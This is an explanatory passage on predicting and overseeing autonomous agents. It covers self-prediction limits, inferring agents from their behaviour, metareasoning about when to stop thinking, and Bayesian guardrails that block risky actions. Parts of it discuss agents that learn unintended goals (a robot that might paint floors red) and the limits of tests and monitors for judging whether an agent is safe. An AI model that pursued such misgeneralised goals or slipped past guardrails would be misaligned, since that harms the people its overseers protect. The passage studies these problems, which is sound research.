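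When the response jumps, there may be no correct prediction to publish. Suppose a driver sees the robot's yes-or-no prediction of whether he will brake, and always does the opposite. Any prediction the robot displays will be wrong, although someone who kept the prediction secret could easily get it right.

### A device asked about its own answer

A device can be in this position even without a contrary driver. A machine that answers only "yes" or "no" cannot correctly answer whether its answer to this very question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no".

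In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert builds a general theorem on this. He considers every complete history that a universe's laws allow. A device is part of that universe, so the history fixes both how somebody sets it up and what it answers. The device can *infer* a quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, if for each value the quantity might have, there is a way to set up the device so that it correctly answers "Is this the value?" in every allowed history with that set-up.

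His first theorem is that every device has some quantity it cannot infer. He proves this by asking the device to predict whether its own answer will be "no". He assumes that the device is part of the universe it is predicting, that it gives one of two answers, that each answer occurs in some history, and that the device succeeds only if it is guaranteed to be right.

This limit holds even in a universe with only two possible histories. Suppose the device is asked "Will the device say no?" and answers "yes" in one history and "no" in the other. The correct answer is "no" in the first history and "yes" in the second, so the device is wrong in both. It would still be wrong if the universe were deterministic and free of chaos, the device had unlimited computing power, and its programmer gave it the correct answer in advance.

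Adding a second device to handle the questions the first can't answer does not avoid the theorem's limit, because the two together form a larger device, which has its own question it can't answer. The second device might well be able to predict the first, but by Wolpert's second theorem, two devices cannot both infer each other if any set-up of one can occur with any set-up of the other. Suppose one robot must say whether another is about to answer "yes", and the other must say whether the first is *not* about to answer "yes". The first robot is right only if their answers match, and the second only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

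In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, because no such intellect could exist inside the universe and be guaranteed to predict all of it, although his argument does not apply to an intellect outside it.

Wolpert's theorem rules out very little that a robot needs to predict. Each device has some question it can't answer correctly, but that question may differ between devices. The guaranteed failure concerns the device's own output, not the child, the van or the brakes. Wolpert doesn't prove that a device can answer all the other questions, but his theorem gives no reason to think it can't answer most of them.

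A robot can also usually predict its own behaviour by deciding what to do. In Asimov's story about the falling weight, the robot's prediction that nobody would be hurt depended on it catching the weight later. Designers could make that prediction reliable by having the robot start the catching routine before it lets go, with no option to cancel. Two robots meeting in a narrow passage don't need to predict each other's moves if both have a rule to keep left.

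### What past behaviour reveals

The people who supervise an agent have to predict it from outside, often using only records of its past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well such records can predict what an agent will do in a new setting. They generously assume that the agent has a world model and always chooses the best action according to that model, that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the model is exactly right about the effects of every action in the original setting.

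In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common kinds, two of which have naturally healthy blood pressure. The system knows exactly how well each treatment works on this population. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. The table shows two world models that fit everything the observer has seen.

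| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients who do well | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| New patients who do well, according to one model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| New patients who do well, according to another model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with the first model will choose treatment B for the new patients, and one with the second will choose A. The observer cannot tell which model the system has, because the two differ only about situations that never arose.

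Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule an action out. In the original records, everyone with healthy blood pressure did well on B, and half of them did well on A. Patients with healthy blood pressure were 40% of the total, so under the new conditions B must help at least 40% of people. A might help up to 80%, which is the 20% it is known to help plus the 60% nobody has observed. The ranges overlap, so either choice is possible. If 80% of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, B would help at least 80% and A at most 60%, and the observer could be certain the system would choose B. An agent is therefore easier to predict in a new setting if similar conditions were common in the old one. Watching it in several settings helps for the same reason.

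At the other extreme, if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour lets the observer rule out any action.

Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. A real agent has limited computing power and may not notice that one action is slightly better than another, so the observer can rule out only actions that are clearly worse. If the agent has learned to pursue a different goal from the one the observer assumes, and the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, the observer cannot rule out any action in the new setting.

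Behaviour also reveals little about how much harm an agent believes it is doing. On a common definition, an action harms a person who would have been better off without it. Suppose 60% of patients would do well on treatment B and 40% on treatment A. Choosing B over A harms the patients who would have done well only on A, who could make up anywhere from zero to 40% of all patients. An agent trying to help as many patients as possible would prescribe B whether it believed that share was zero or 40%.

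All these results are about behaviour alone. An observer who can inspect the agent's world model, or who knows something about which causes affect which outcomes, can narrow the possibilities further. Supervisors can also test the agent under the new conditions before they rely on it. They might test the delivery robot on a closed road with wet leaves and a dummy in place of the child.

### Predicting a more intelligent agent

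Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its goals and however long they study it. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

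The argument proves less than this suggests. A person can predict a decision without being able to reach it unaided. Someone with a copy of a chess program can find out its next move by running the copy, but will still lose to the program without the copy. At most, the proof shows that people cannot predict *every* decision unaided. They could still predict most of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. Unpredictability doesn't require intelligence either, since the halting problem applies to very simple programs.

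A well-known reply is that outcomes can be predictable when moves are not. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its next move, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on this "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Greater ability can even make an outcome easier to predict, as in noughts and crosses, where a perfect player never loses but a small child might.

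The reply works well for chess because only the result matters and no move can hurt anybody. The fleet agent's owners, however, might be sure that every parcel will arrive by noon without knowing whether the robots will cut through a crowd outside a school to deliver them. Yampolskiy points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state, and thinks most of them are unsafe. For an agent told to avoid harm, the path is a large part of what people need to predict.

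The reply also assumes that people know the agent's goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, argue that this usually assumes what it needs to show. If "goal" is just a summary of what a system tends to do, people have to predict the system's behaviour before they can know its goal. If the system acquires its goal in training, people may be mistaken about what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might have learned to seek red floors, and might start painting the ground if someone gave it red paint. They grant that a goal built in by hand would solve the problem, but don't expect advanced systems to have one.

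They also argue that no simple test could establish that a highly intelligent agent is safe. They say an agent cannot be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons, but it could run any test much simpler than itself. If such a test could show whether the agent would end up doing harm, the agent could use it to learn the result of its own deliberation in advance, which they say is impossible.

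This argument is persuasive only for tests that must anticipate the agent's reasoning. A test can instead establish a fact about every decision the agent could make. In the fleet example, the fixed speed limiter lets both the agent and its supervisors know before planning starts that no command will exceed the limit, even if the supervisors could never have come up with the plan.

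## When to stop thinking and act

A speed limiter rules out some of the robot's actions in advance. The robot still has to choose among the rest, and the street changes while it chooses, so it needs a way to decide how long to think. Computer scientists call this *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how much to reason and about what.

### Judging programs instead of actions

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards of rationality that the robot's designers could aim for.

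| Standard | What it requires of the robot |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best action at every instant, as if computing took no time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the action that was best when it started thinking |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, do whatever thinking leads to the best result once the cost of thinking is included |
| Bounded optimality | Run the program that does best on average, given its machine and surroundings |

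Perfect rationality is unattainable, and an agent with calculative rationality may reach its answer too late, so metalevel rationality seems the obvious alternative. The statistician I. J. Good called it type II rationality in 1971 and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

Good discussed how type II rationality might apply to chess. A type II program with one minute for a move would examine exactly the continuations that lead it to the best choice within that minute. But working out which continuations those are may take far longer than a minute. Good proposed a fairly simple rule for guiding the search, which was nearly practical but far from optimal by his definition.

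Russell and Subramanian attribute the problem to judging decisions one at a time, and propose judging the program instead. A rule that takes little computation will sometimes send the program down a poor line of thought when a better one was available. Over thousands of decisions, the same rule may still do better than any alternative the machine could run. Designers also control only the program, which produces both the thinking and the actions.

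Eric Horvitz had used the term *bounded optimality* in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian gave it an exact definition. Let *M* be the machine, *E* the range of environments it may meet, each with a probability, and *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) the average utility that program *l* achieves there. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest average among all the programs *M* can run:

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l*</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

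There is always a best program for a given machine and task, because the machine can hold only a finite number of different programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> of them, and at least one has the best expected results in timed tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

A bounded-optimal program is the best one its hardware can run, but it may still not be good enough. If a robot's processor is too slow to track a running child, even the best program for it will sometimes hit one, so the robot should have a better processor or stay indoors. Which program counts as best also depends on the designers, who decide how heavily to score an injury and which streets to include in the average.

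### The value of another second

A robot can stop thinking whenever it chooses only if it has a usable answer by then. An *anytime algorithm* can be stopped at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. For example, an anytime route planner quickly finds a path and then keeps shortening it. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) write that such a procedure should give some benefit after even a little computing, never give worse answers as it runs longer, lose little when its time is cut slightly, and eventually reach the ideal answer.

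The *value of computation* is the expected gain from a better choice after more thinking, minus the loss from the delay. The agent should keep thinking while this value is positive. Horvitz and Breese calculate it for a doctor who needs a diagnosis while the patient's condition deteriorates, and the same calculation applies to an agent at the kerb deciding when to cross the road.

Suppose the robot can slow down immediately, which scores 0, and the best possible plan would score 100. Thinking for *t* seconds yields a plan worth 100(1 − e<sup>−*t*/2</sup>), and each second of delay costs *c* points. The net value is

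100(1 − e<sup>−*t*/2</sup>) − *ct*

After *t* seconds, the plan improves by 50e<sup>−*t*/2</sup> points a second. The robot should stop when that rate falls to *c*, at *t* = 2 ln(50/*c*).

| Cost of delay per second | Best thinking time | Value of the plan | Cost of the delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 seconds | 90 | 23 | 67 |
| 25 | 1.4 seconds | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 50 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

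If delay loses 50 points a second or more, even the first instant of thought loses at least as much as it gains, so the robot should act at once. In Horvitz and Breese's own example, doubling the penalty for delay cuts the best thinking time from 9.2 seconds to 2.2.

Underestimating the urgency can be worse than not thinking at all. A robot that estimates that delay loses 5 points a second, when it actually loses 25, will think for 4.6 seconds and get a net value of −25. Overestimating the urgency does less harm. If the robot estimates a loss of 25 points a second and the actual loss is 5, it stops after 1.4 seconds with a net value of 43 instead of 67. Under this formula, a robot that is unsure about the urgency should lean towards acting early, provided its immediate action is safe.

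The formula also assumes that improvement follows a smooth curve the robot knows beforehand, which is often false when a robot is planning its movements. *Learning When to Quit* (Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2021) describes a wall with a wide gap at the far end and a narrow one in the middle. A standard planner, which tries out random positions and links them into paths, usually finds the long path through the wide gap first. It shortens that path gradually, and the length drops sharply if it finds the narrow gap. In 20 runs of the same problem, the drop came at different times, and it may not come before time runs out.

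Past progress is therefore a poor guide to what the planner has yet to find. A robot that extrapolated from the slow improvement just before the jump would estimate that further thinking was nearly worthless. Sung and colleagues instead train a stopping rule on earlier problems. They let the planner run for a long time on each one, work out afterwards when it should have stopped, and train a neural network to predict that moment. The network can then take into account that a jump is often still to come in this kind of building, but its training gives no basis for predicting one in a building unlike those it was trained on.

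### Thinking while the world moves on

Dividing up thinking time can be hard even when progress is perfectly predictable. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5am. The company knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best schedule spends three on one city and two on another, saving 2.5 units. With six hours, the company should instead spend all six on the third city, saving 4 units.

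Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete in general. It becomes tractable if each extra hour brings less improvement than the one before. They note that real algorithms often break this condition, because many have a set-up phase that produces no improvement. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate is also NP-hard, even if the agent can evaluate each one in a single step.

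Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a Mars rover that must decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Lin treats thinking as one of the rover's actions. At each step the rover either follows its current plan or "does nothing" and thinks, and in both cases the world changes and the rover incurs a penalty. The state of the problem includes both the state of the world and the exact internal state of the planning program, because the benefit of more thinking depends on how far the program has got.

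With this set-up, deciding when to think becomes an ordinary planning problem. Lin proves that solving it takes at most polynomially longer than running the original planner to the end, but it does take longer. Writing the problem down also requires knowing how the planner's internal state will develop, and the only general way to find out is to run the planner until it finishes. By then the rover has already solved the original problem, so it no longer needs to decide how long to think about it.

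The extra computation also leads to a regress. If deciding how long to think itself takes a lot of computation, the rover has to decide how long to spend on that decision, then how long to spend on deciding that, and so on, with each level taking more computation than the one below.

Lin avoids the regress with a rule that takes too little computation to need managing. The rover assumes that it can think for only one more step and will then follow whatever plan it has. It compares the expected cost of acting now with the expected cost of thinking for one more step and then acting, and thinks if the second is lower. It predicts the effect of that step with a planner that keeps an upper limit on the cost of each option, assuming that the next step will lower each limit by no more than the last step did. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of possible actions. The rover repeats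 it at every step, so it may still think for a long time in total.

Lin tested the rule in simulated worlds of 10,000 squares, where wind pushes the agent around. In the simplest world, where the agent stays in place while it thinks, the rule beat simpler policies, such as thinking for a fixed number of steps at the start, even when those policies had the best settings. The rule did badly in a world where the wind carries the agent away from its goal while it thinks. The best policy there was to think for one to three steps and then act.

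The rule failed when the agent entered a square it had never considered before. The agent had no record of recent progress there, so the rule made it stop and think. Meanwhile the wind blew it into another unfamiliar square, where the same thing happened. The rule did much better when Lin added a wind that gave lost agents a way back to the goal. This failure matters for safety because pausing to think in an unfamiliar situation, though probably prudent for a robot standing on a pavement, may be the most dangerous choice available to a robot halfway across a road or a drone in a gust.

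Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, have since improved on Lin's rule with a method that learns from practice. In their example, a robot crosses a building with patches of radiation, where it absorbs a dose whether it is moving or planning. A robot following Lin's rule accounts for the radiation where it is standing, but it looks only one step ahead, so it can't choose to walk to a spot with less radiation and plan there.

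The learned rule does this. In one run, the robot planned briefly at the start, moved to a square with little radiation, planned for longer there, and then stopped only once more on an 80-step journey. Across 1,000 test problems, Lin's rule incurred 2.4 times the avoidable penalty of the learned rule. An older rule, which Budd, Lacerda and Hawes presented in *Stop! Planner Time*, allowed planning only before setting off and incurred 2.9 times the penalty of the learned rule. The delivery robot would do the equivalent by planning the whole crossing while still on the pavement, leaving as little as possible to decide in the road.

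Learning also avoids the regress, because the heavy computation happens before the robot starts work. But the robot needs practice problems that resemble the ones it will meet. Budd and colleagues trained on 10,000 of them and assumed that the robot's world model was accurate, except for things the robot knew it hadn't yet observed. They describe metareasoning with an uncertain model as largely an open problem.

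### Planning against a deadline

A fixed penalty for each second of delay suits a robot that is only running late. When a child may step into the robot's path, delay does almost no harm until the last moment at which the robot can still stop, and a great deal after that. If the robot will reach the child in three seconds and needs one second to brake, it has two seconds to think.

Russell and Subramanian prove that, for a deadline known in advance, the bounded-optimal program runs only the procedure with the best expected result among those that finish in time.

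The answer changes if the robot doesn't know when the deadline will come. Suppose the child will move within the next two seconds, with every moment equally likely. The robot has a quick check that takes 0.2 seconds and gives a decision worth 60 points, and a full analysis that takes one second and gives a decision worth 90. If the child moves before the robot has a result, the robot scores 0. Running only the full analysis gives an expected score of 45, because half the time the child moves first. Running only the quick check gives 54. Running the quick check and then the full analysis gives 66, because the robot has a result to act on 90% of the time and has the better one 40% of the time.

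Russell and Subramanian tested this idea on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks, ranging from quick and inaccurate to slow and accurate. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular. They conclude that an agent facing unexpected demands should have "a variety of default behaviours of graded sophistication".

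Finding the best sequence is itself a metareasoning problem, but here it is manageable. Forty networks give about a trillion possible selections, and Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best in about 1.3 million steps. The designers do this once, before the machine is in use, so it takes no time during operation.

These results assume that the robot can detect when its deadline arrives. The next letter trips a sensor, and the child's first step shows up on the camera, so the robot can stop thinking and use its best answer so far. A car coming out from behind the van may arrive without any such warning. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent in that position as "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff" and leave the case aside. It is probably the most important case for safety, and the robot can do little about it except act early.

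Options may also expire at different times. In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues consider a traveller who could reach the airport by bus or taxi. Planning the bus journey is worthwhile only if the plan is ready before the bus leaves. If two half-made plans each need five more minutes and both expire in six, the traveller should finish one and abandon the other, because dividing the time equally would leave both unfinished.

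Shperberg and colleagues look for the schedule with the best chance of completing at least one plan in time. When the deadlines are known, at least one optimal schedule works on each plan in a single block, in order of deadline. Choosing the length of each block is still NP-hard, though it becomes tractable if returns diminish in a suitable way. When the deadlines are uncertain, a fixed schedule may no longer be best, because the agent can learn from an early failure. The gain can be small. In one of their examples, changing the schedule after an early failure raises the chance of success from 75% to 75.5%.

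A robot must also leave time to carry out its plan. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) describe a robot cook that needs a pot and has 15 minutes to serve a meal. One pot is nearby under a stack of dishes, and another is far away but unobstructed. The robot doesn't know how long it will take to plan the arm movements for either option or to carry them out. Choosing where to spend its planning time is again NP-hard, even if the robot sees perfectly and its actions never go wrong.

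Sung and colleagues argue that the usual value of computation doesn't fit this problem, because it assesses each computation separately and here the whole series has to fit within one deadline. For example, if a plan takes five minutes to complete, the first minute achieves nothing on its own, so the cook's robot would not start if it followed a rule that looks only one step ahead. They instead use an approximate scheduler based on how long each option has tended to take. In their tests, it did almost as well as a much more thorough search and needed negligible computing time.

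### A car that monitors its own assumptions

Besides deciding how long to run a planner, an agent can decide whether that planner is the right one for the situation. Svegliato, Wray and colleagues apply this idea to a self-driving car in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*.

The car's main program assumes that nothing is in the way when it plans a route. A monitor tracks the probability of each kind of obstacle: a static one such as a parked car, one that stops and starts like a garbage truck, or one that moves erratically like an animal. If an obstacle seems likely, the monitor suspends the main program and starts a small program written for that kind of obstacle. The car can also wait or edge forward to get a better view. If it doesn't recognise the obstacle, it hands control to the driver.

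Dividing the work this way keeps the computation small. Each obstacle program has 40 possible states. A single model that combined 30 road junctions with all three kinds of obstacle would have 30 × 40<sup>3</sup>, or 1.92 million, states. The separate models have 150 states in total, plus 16 for the monitor.

Svegliato and colleagues compared versions of the car on a route with 12 obstacles, three of which it had no program for.

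| Programs available | Obstacles that stopped the trip | Share of time driving itself | Handovers to the driver | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main program only | 12 | – | – | – |
| Main program and driver | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750 seconds |
| Main program, driver and all three obstacle programs | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 600 seconds |

They also ran the full system on a real road, past a parked car, a slow car and an unpredictable pedestrian.

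The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because the set-up assumes that the driver can deal with anything. Svegliato and colleagues also prove that the car can handle any obstacle, but only if it detects and identifies the obstacle and can stop and wait safely until the way is clear, which isn't possible on every road. Each safe transfer of control to the driver and back takes eight seconds. A child running at three metres a second would cover 24 metres in that time, so the driver can help with a badly parked lorry but not with a child who runs out.

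Within those limits, the design still has an advantage over a rule that only sets how long the planner runs, because the monitor checks whether the planner's model applies at all. The route planner's model contains no obstacles, so more planning would never have revealed the garbage truck. The monitor can check only for the kinds of failure that its designers listed, plus a general category for anomalies it detects but can't identify.

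### Language models that reason before answering

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They resemble anytime algorithms because software can cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer. Jindal and colleagues found that longer thinking helped the models they tested, but those models were answering written questions, and nothing in the scene changed while they reasoned. The results don't show how long a robot in a street should let its model reason before acting.

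Language models also lack one property on Horvitz and Breese's list, which is that the answer never gets worse with more time. A route planner has this property because it can measure each new path and keep the shortest. A language model often has no such measure, so it may reach the right answer early, keep reasoning, and replace it with a wrong one. Extra reasoning is therefore safer when something outside the model can score the candidate answers, for example by checking a proposed movement against the robot's weight limit. It is less reliable for judging whether a child looks about to run, because the model has only its own impression to compare with.

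More reasoning cannot reveal what a car's camera missed, but a driving model that lists more things that might be behind a van may decide to slow down.

### Relying on the agent's own estimate

An agent that decides for itself when to stop thinking must estimate what further thinking would reveal. This is a serious weakness in an agent told to avoid harm, because the estimate usually comes from the same world model that may have missed the danger.

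Suppose the robot has a plan that looks safe but could spend one more second checking for a cyclist behind the van. The delay would lose it half a point, and hitting a cyclist would lose it 10,000. If the check would always reveal a cyclist in time, it is worth making whenever the chance that one is there is above 1 in 20,000. The robot's model puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, so the robot values the check at a tenth of a point and skips it. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the check was worth ten points, 20 times the penalty for the delay. In that case, the robot applied the value of computation correctly but made a bad decision because its model underestimated the chance of a cyclist, and it could not detect that error from its calculation.

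Experience may not teach an agent to check enough before it acts. Suppose a robot can take a second to check for cyclists, and there is a cyclist in only 1 of every 1,000 encounters. In the other 999, the robot arrives a second earlier if it skips the check. An agent that learns from its own results can easily learn to check less, because every unnecessary check delays it immediately, while skipping a check rarely causes harm.

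Training a stopping rule in advance has a similar weakness. A rare hazard may never appear in the practice problems, and training would then discourage the agent from spending time looking for it.

Russell and Subramanian prove a limit on the loss such errors can cause. If each procedure the agent has learned is within *ε* of the best of its kind, and the agent's estimate of how good each procedure is has an error of at most *ε*<sub>*q*</sub>, then the program built from them falls short of the ideal by at most *ε* + 2*ε*<sub>*q*</sub>. The estimation error counts twice because the agent may overrate the procedure it picks and underrate the one it should have picked. This limit applies to average performance in the environment where the agent trained. It is also reassuring only if the estimation errors are small, and when an injury loses the agent 10,000 points, misjudging its probability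 by one in a thousand already produces an error of ten points.

Designers can check part of the robot's estimate independently. Sung and colleagues let their planner run long past the point where a robot would have had to act, to see what more planning would have found. Each night, the delivery company could similarly use a large computer to replay the day's recorded decisions with a thousand times as much computing time and identify plans that had looked safe but weren't. If many of these cases occurred near schools, the company could require a longer check there, regardless of the robot's estimate of its value.

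That would reveal the dangers that the robot had no time to compute, but not those missing from its world model, because the replay uses the same model. To find those dangers, the company needs records of what happened, including near misses. The robot also needs a rule for when it has run out of time and still can't tell whether its plan is safe. A prepared fallback action, such as braking to a stop, works only if the robot starts it while there is still room to stop.

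## How cautious to be when the chance of harm is uncertain

On a cold morning, a delivery robot reaches the top of a steep path. People are waiting at the bottom, and if the robot skids it will hit one of them. The tarmac is shiny, and the robot's world model has two explanations. Under hypothesis A, which has a probability of 0.99, the path is only wet, and the chance of hitting someone if the robot goes down is 0.001. Under hypothesis B, which has a probability of 0.01, the path is icy and that chance is 0.5. The robot's company forbids any action with more than a 0.01 chance of injuring someone.

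Whether the robot may go down depends on how it combines these figures. An *average-risk rule* multiplies each hypothesis's chance of harm by the hypothesis's probability and adds the results:

(0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.006

This is below the limit, so the robot may go. A *worst-case rule* uses the highest chance of harm under any hypothesis. That is 0.5, so the robot must stay where it is.

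If the probabilities are right, 0.006 is the correct chance of an injury given what the robot knows. A company whose robots made 1,000 unrelated decisions like this one should expect about six injuries. But this path is either wet or icy. If it is icy, 0.006 understates the danger by a factor of about 80, and robots that keep using the path will repeat the mistake. A hundred descents of the path have the same expected total as a hundred unrelated decisions, 0.6 injuries, but they carry a 1 in 100 chance of about 50 injuries if nobody stops the robots first.

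The worst-case rule has the opposite fault. Someone can always think of a hypothesis under which an action is disastrous, for example that a drain cover on the path is about to give way. If every such hypothesis counts, however improbable, the rule forbids everything, so a usable version has to ignore some of them.

### Worst cases among plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways of doing this for a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. The paper compares the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote goes wrong if that person is in the minority. Adopting the committee's most alarming estimate would never understate the risk, but it would ignore that some members' theories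 fit the evidence much better than others'.

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after the agent observes the evidence (its *posterior*) is proportional to its probability beforehand (its *prior*) multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true.

The *product rule*, as we can call it, multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by its chance of harm, then uses the chance of harm from the hypothesis with the largest product. On the path, the products are 0.00099 for A and 0.005 for B, so the rule uses B's chance of harm, 0.5, and forbids the descent.

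The *plausible-set rule* ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable. It keeps each hypothesis whose posterior is at least *α* times the total posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, then takes the highest chance of harm among the hypotheses kept as its estimate of the risk. If *α* is 0.01 or less, B stays in the set and the rule forbids the descent. If *α* is higher, only A remains, the estimated risk is 0.001, and the robot may descend.

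Evidence can change these verdicts. Suppose the robot can try the path a few times while nobody is at the bottom to be hurt. It would skid once in 1,000 tries on a wet path and half the time on an icy one, so each descent without a skid roughly halves the probability of ice.

| Clean test descents | Probability of ice | Average-risk rule | Product rule | Plausible-set rule (*α* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
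| 0 | 1% | permits | forbids | forbids |
| 3 | 0.13% | permits | permits | forbids |
| 4 | 0.06% | permits | permits | permits |

### Why the cautious estimate is high enough

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the cautious rules use an estimate of the chance of harm that is at least as high as the true chance. The main condition is that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one and gives it a prior probability above zero.

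The product rule also needs independent observations, each a fresh draw from the same source, like repeated skid tests on an unchanging path. With enough of them, the true hypothesis is certain to overtake every rival and stay ahead. The rest of the proof is short. Let *T* be the true hypothesis and *S* the one the product rule selects, and write *P* for a hypothesis's posterior and *H* for its chance of harm. Then

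*P*(*T*) × *H*(*S*) ≥ *P*(*S*) × *H*(*S*) ≥ *P*(*T*) × *H*(*T*)

The left-hand inequality holds because the truth now has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one because *S* has the largest product. Dividing by *P*(*T*) gives *H*(*S*) ≥ *H*(*T*), so the estimate is at least as high as the true chance.

However, nobody can tell when the true hypothesis has become the most probable one. On an icy path, the robot would still make three clean descents in a row one time in eight. The product rule would then permit a fourth descent with people at the bottom, because it would use a risk of 0.001 when the true risk is 0.5.

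An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it has already done. The true hypothesis may then never become the most probable, but its probability is unlikely to fall very far. Suppose the path is icy and the robot gives this a probability of 1 in 100. One test is equally likely to end in a skid, which raises the probability to 1 in 1.2, or in a clean descent, which lowers it to 1 in 198.8. The average of 1.2 and 198.8 is 100, the same as the starting figure.

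If the posterior probability of the true hypothesis is 1 in *W*, then *W* does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare *W* to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that the price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise people could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting. So for any *δ*, the chance that the true hypothesis's posterior ever falls below *δ* times its prior is at most *δ*.

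If the designers choose an *α* smaller than *δ* times the truth's prior, the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set permanently with probability at least 1 − *δ*. As long as it stays there, the rule's estimate of an action's risk cannot be too low. On the icy path, an *α* of 0.001 and a prior of 0.01 mean the rule will wrongly discard the ice hypothesis at most about one time in ten. The actual figure is about 1 in 16, the chance of four clean descents in a row.

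The guarantee requires more caution when the list of hypotheses is longer. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a million and the designers want 95% confidence, *α* has to be below one in 20 million. The plausible set may then include many hypotheses that the evidence has almost refuted, and for nearly any action, one of them will probably predict harm.

### The exploding slot machine

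Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible patterns, few enough to calculate every posterior exactly. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but it ends early if a payout exceeds a threshold, because the machine explodes. The levers that pay best are therefore also the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety.

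The experiment used 10,000 games for each setting. A guardrail given the hidden pattern prevented nearly all explosions when the limit on risk was strict, but many still occurred when the limit was 0.1. A risk of 0.1 on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion, so a limit on the risk of a single action has to account for how many actions the agent will take.

The average-risk rule also prevented explosions under strict limits and allowed many under loose ones. The plausible-set rule blocked very little when *α* was near 1, and the machine often exploded, but near 0 it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it performed much like the average-risk rule, sometimes a little better or worse. The product rule was about as strict as the plausible-set rule with a low *α*.

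With a large *α*, the plausible-set rule overestimated the risk much more often than the theory required, but most of the overestimates were for less dangerous levers, where they mattered less. The rule usually *underestimated* the risk of levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A designer who checked only how often the rule overestimated the risk would have missed this.

These results make averaging look about as good as the plausible-set rule at moderate settings, but the experiment favoured averaging. The computer picked the hidden pattern at random, with every pattern equally likely, and the agent started with those same probabilities. Its average was therefore the true chance of an explosion given what it had seen. A robot in a street can't be sure that its starting probabilities are right, and errors in them can make its average wrong.

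### When the true hypothesis is missing

The agent in the experiment also had the correct hypothesis among those it considered, which a real agent may not. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two biased ones. Suppose one lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the agent will consider the 70% coin about 4,800 times as probable as the other, although both hypotheses are wrong. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven in more than a third of all runs of 100 tosses. If the tosses continue, the agent will keep switching forever between near certainty about one bias and near certainty about the other.

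Both of the robot's hypotheses assume that the path's condition stays the same all day. If the path is wet at noon and freezes after dark, a dozen safe descents at noon will nearly rule out the ice hypothesis, and every rule in the table will permit a descent at night. Planning for the worst of the listed hypotheses doesn't protect against a danger that none of them includes. With independent data, the agent will at least settle on the hypotheses that best match its observations, but these can still be badly wrong about a rare accident.

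The agent also has to calculate the posteriors, which can be intractable even for a modest network of causes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, raise both objections to Bayesian methods for avoiding irreparable mistakes. They write that a finite list of possible environments would meet both requirements but is unrealistic in many real settings.

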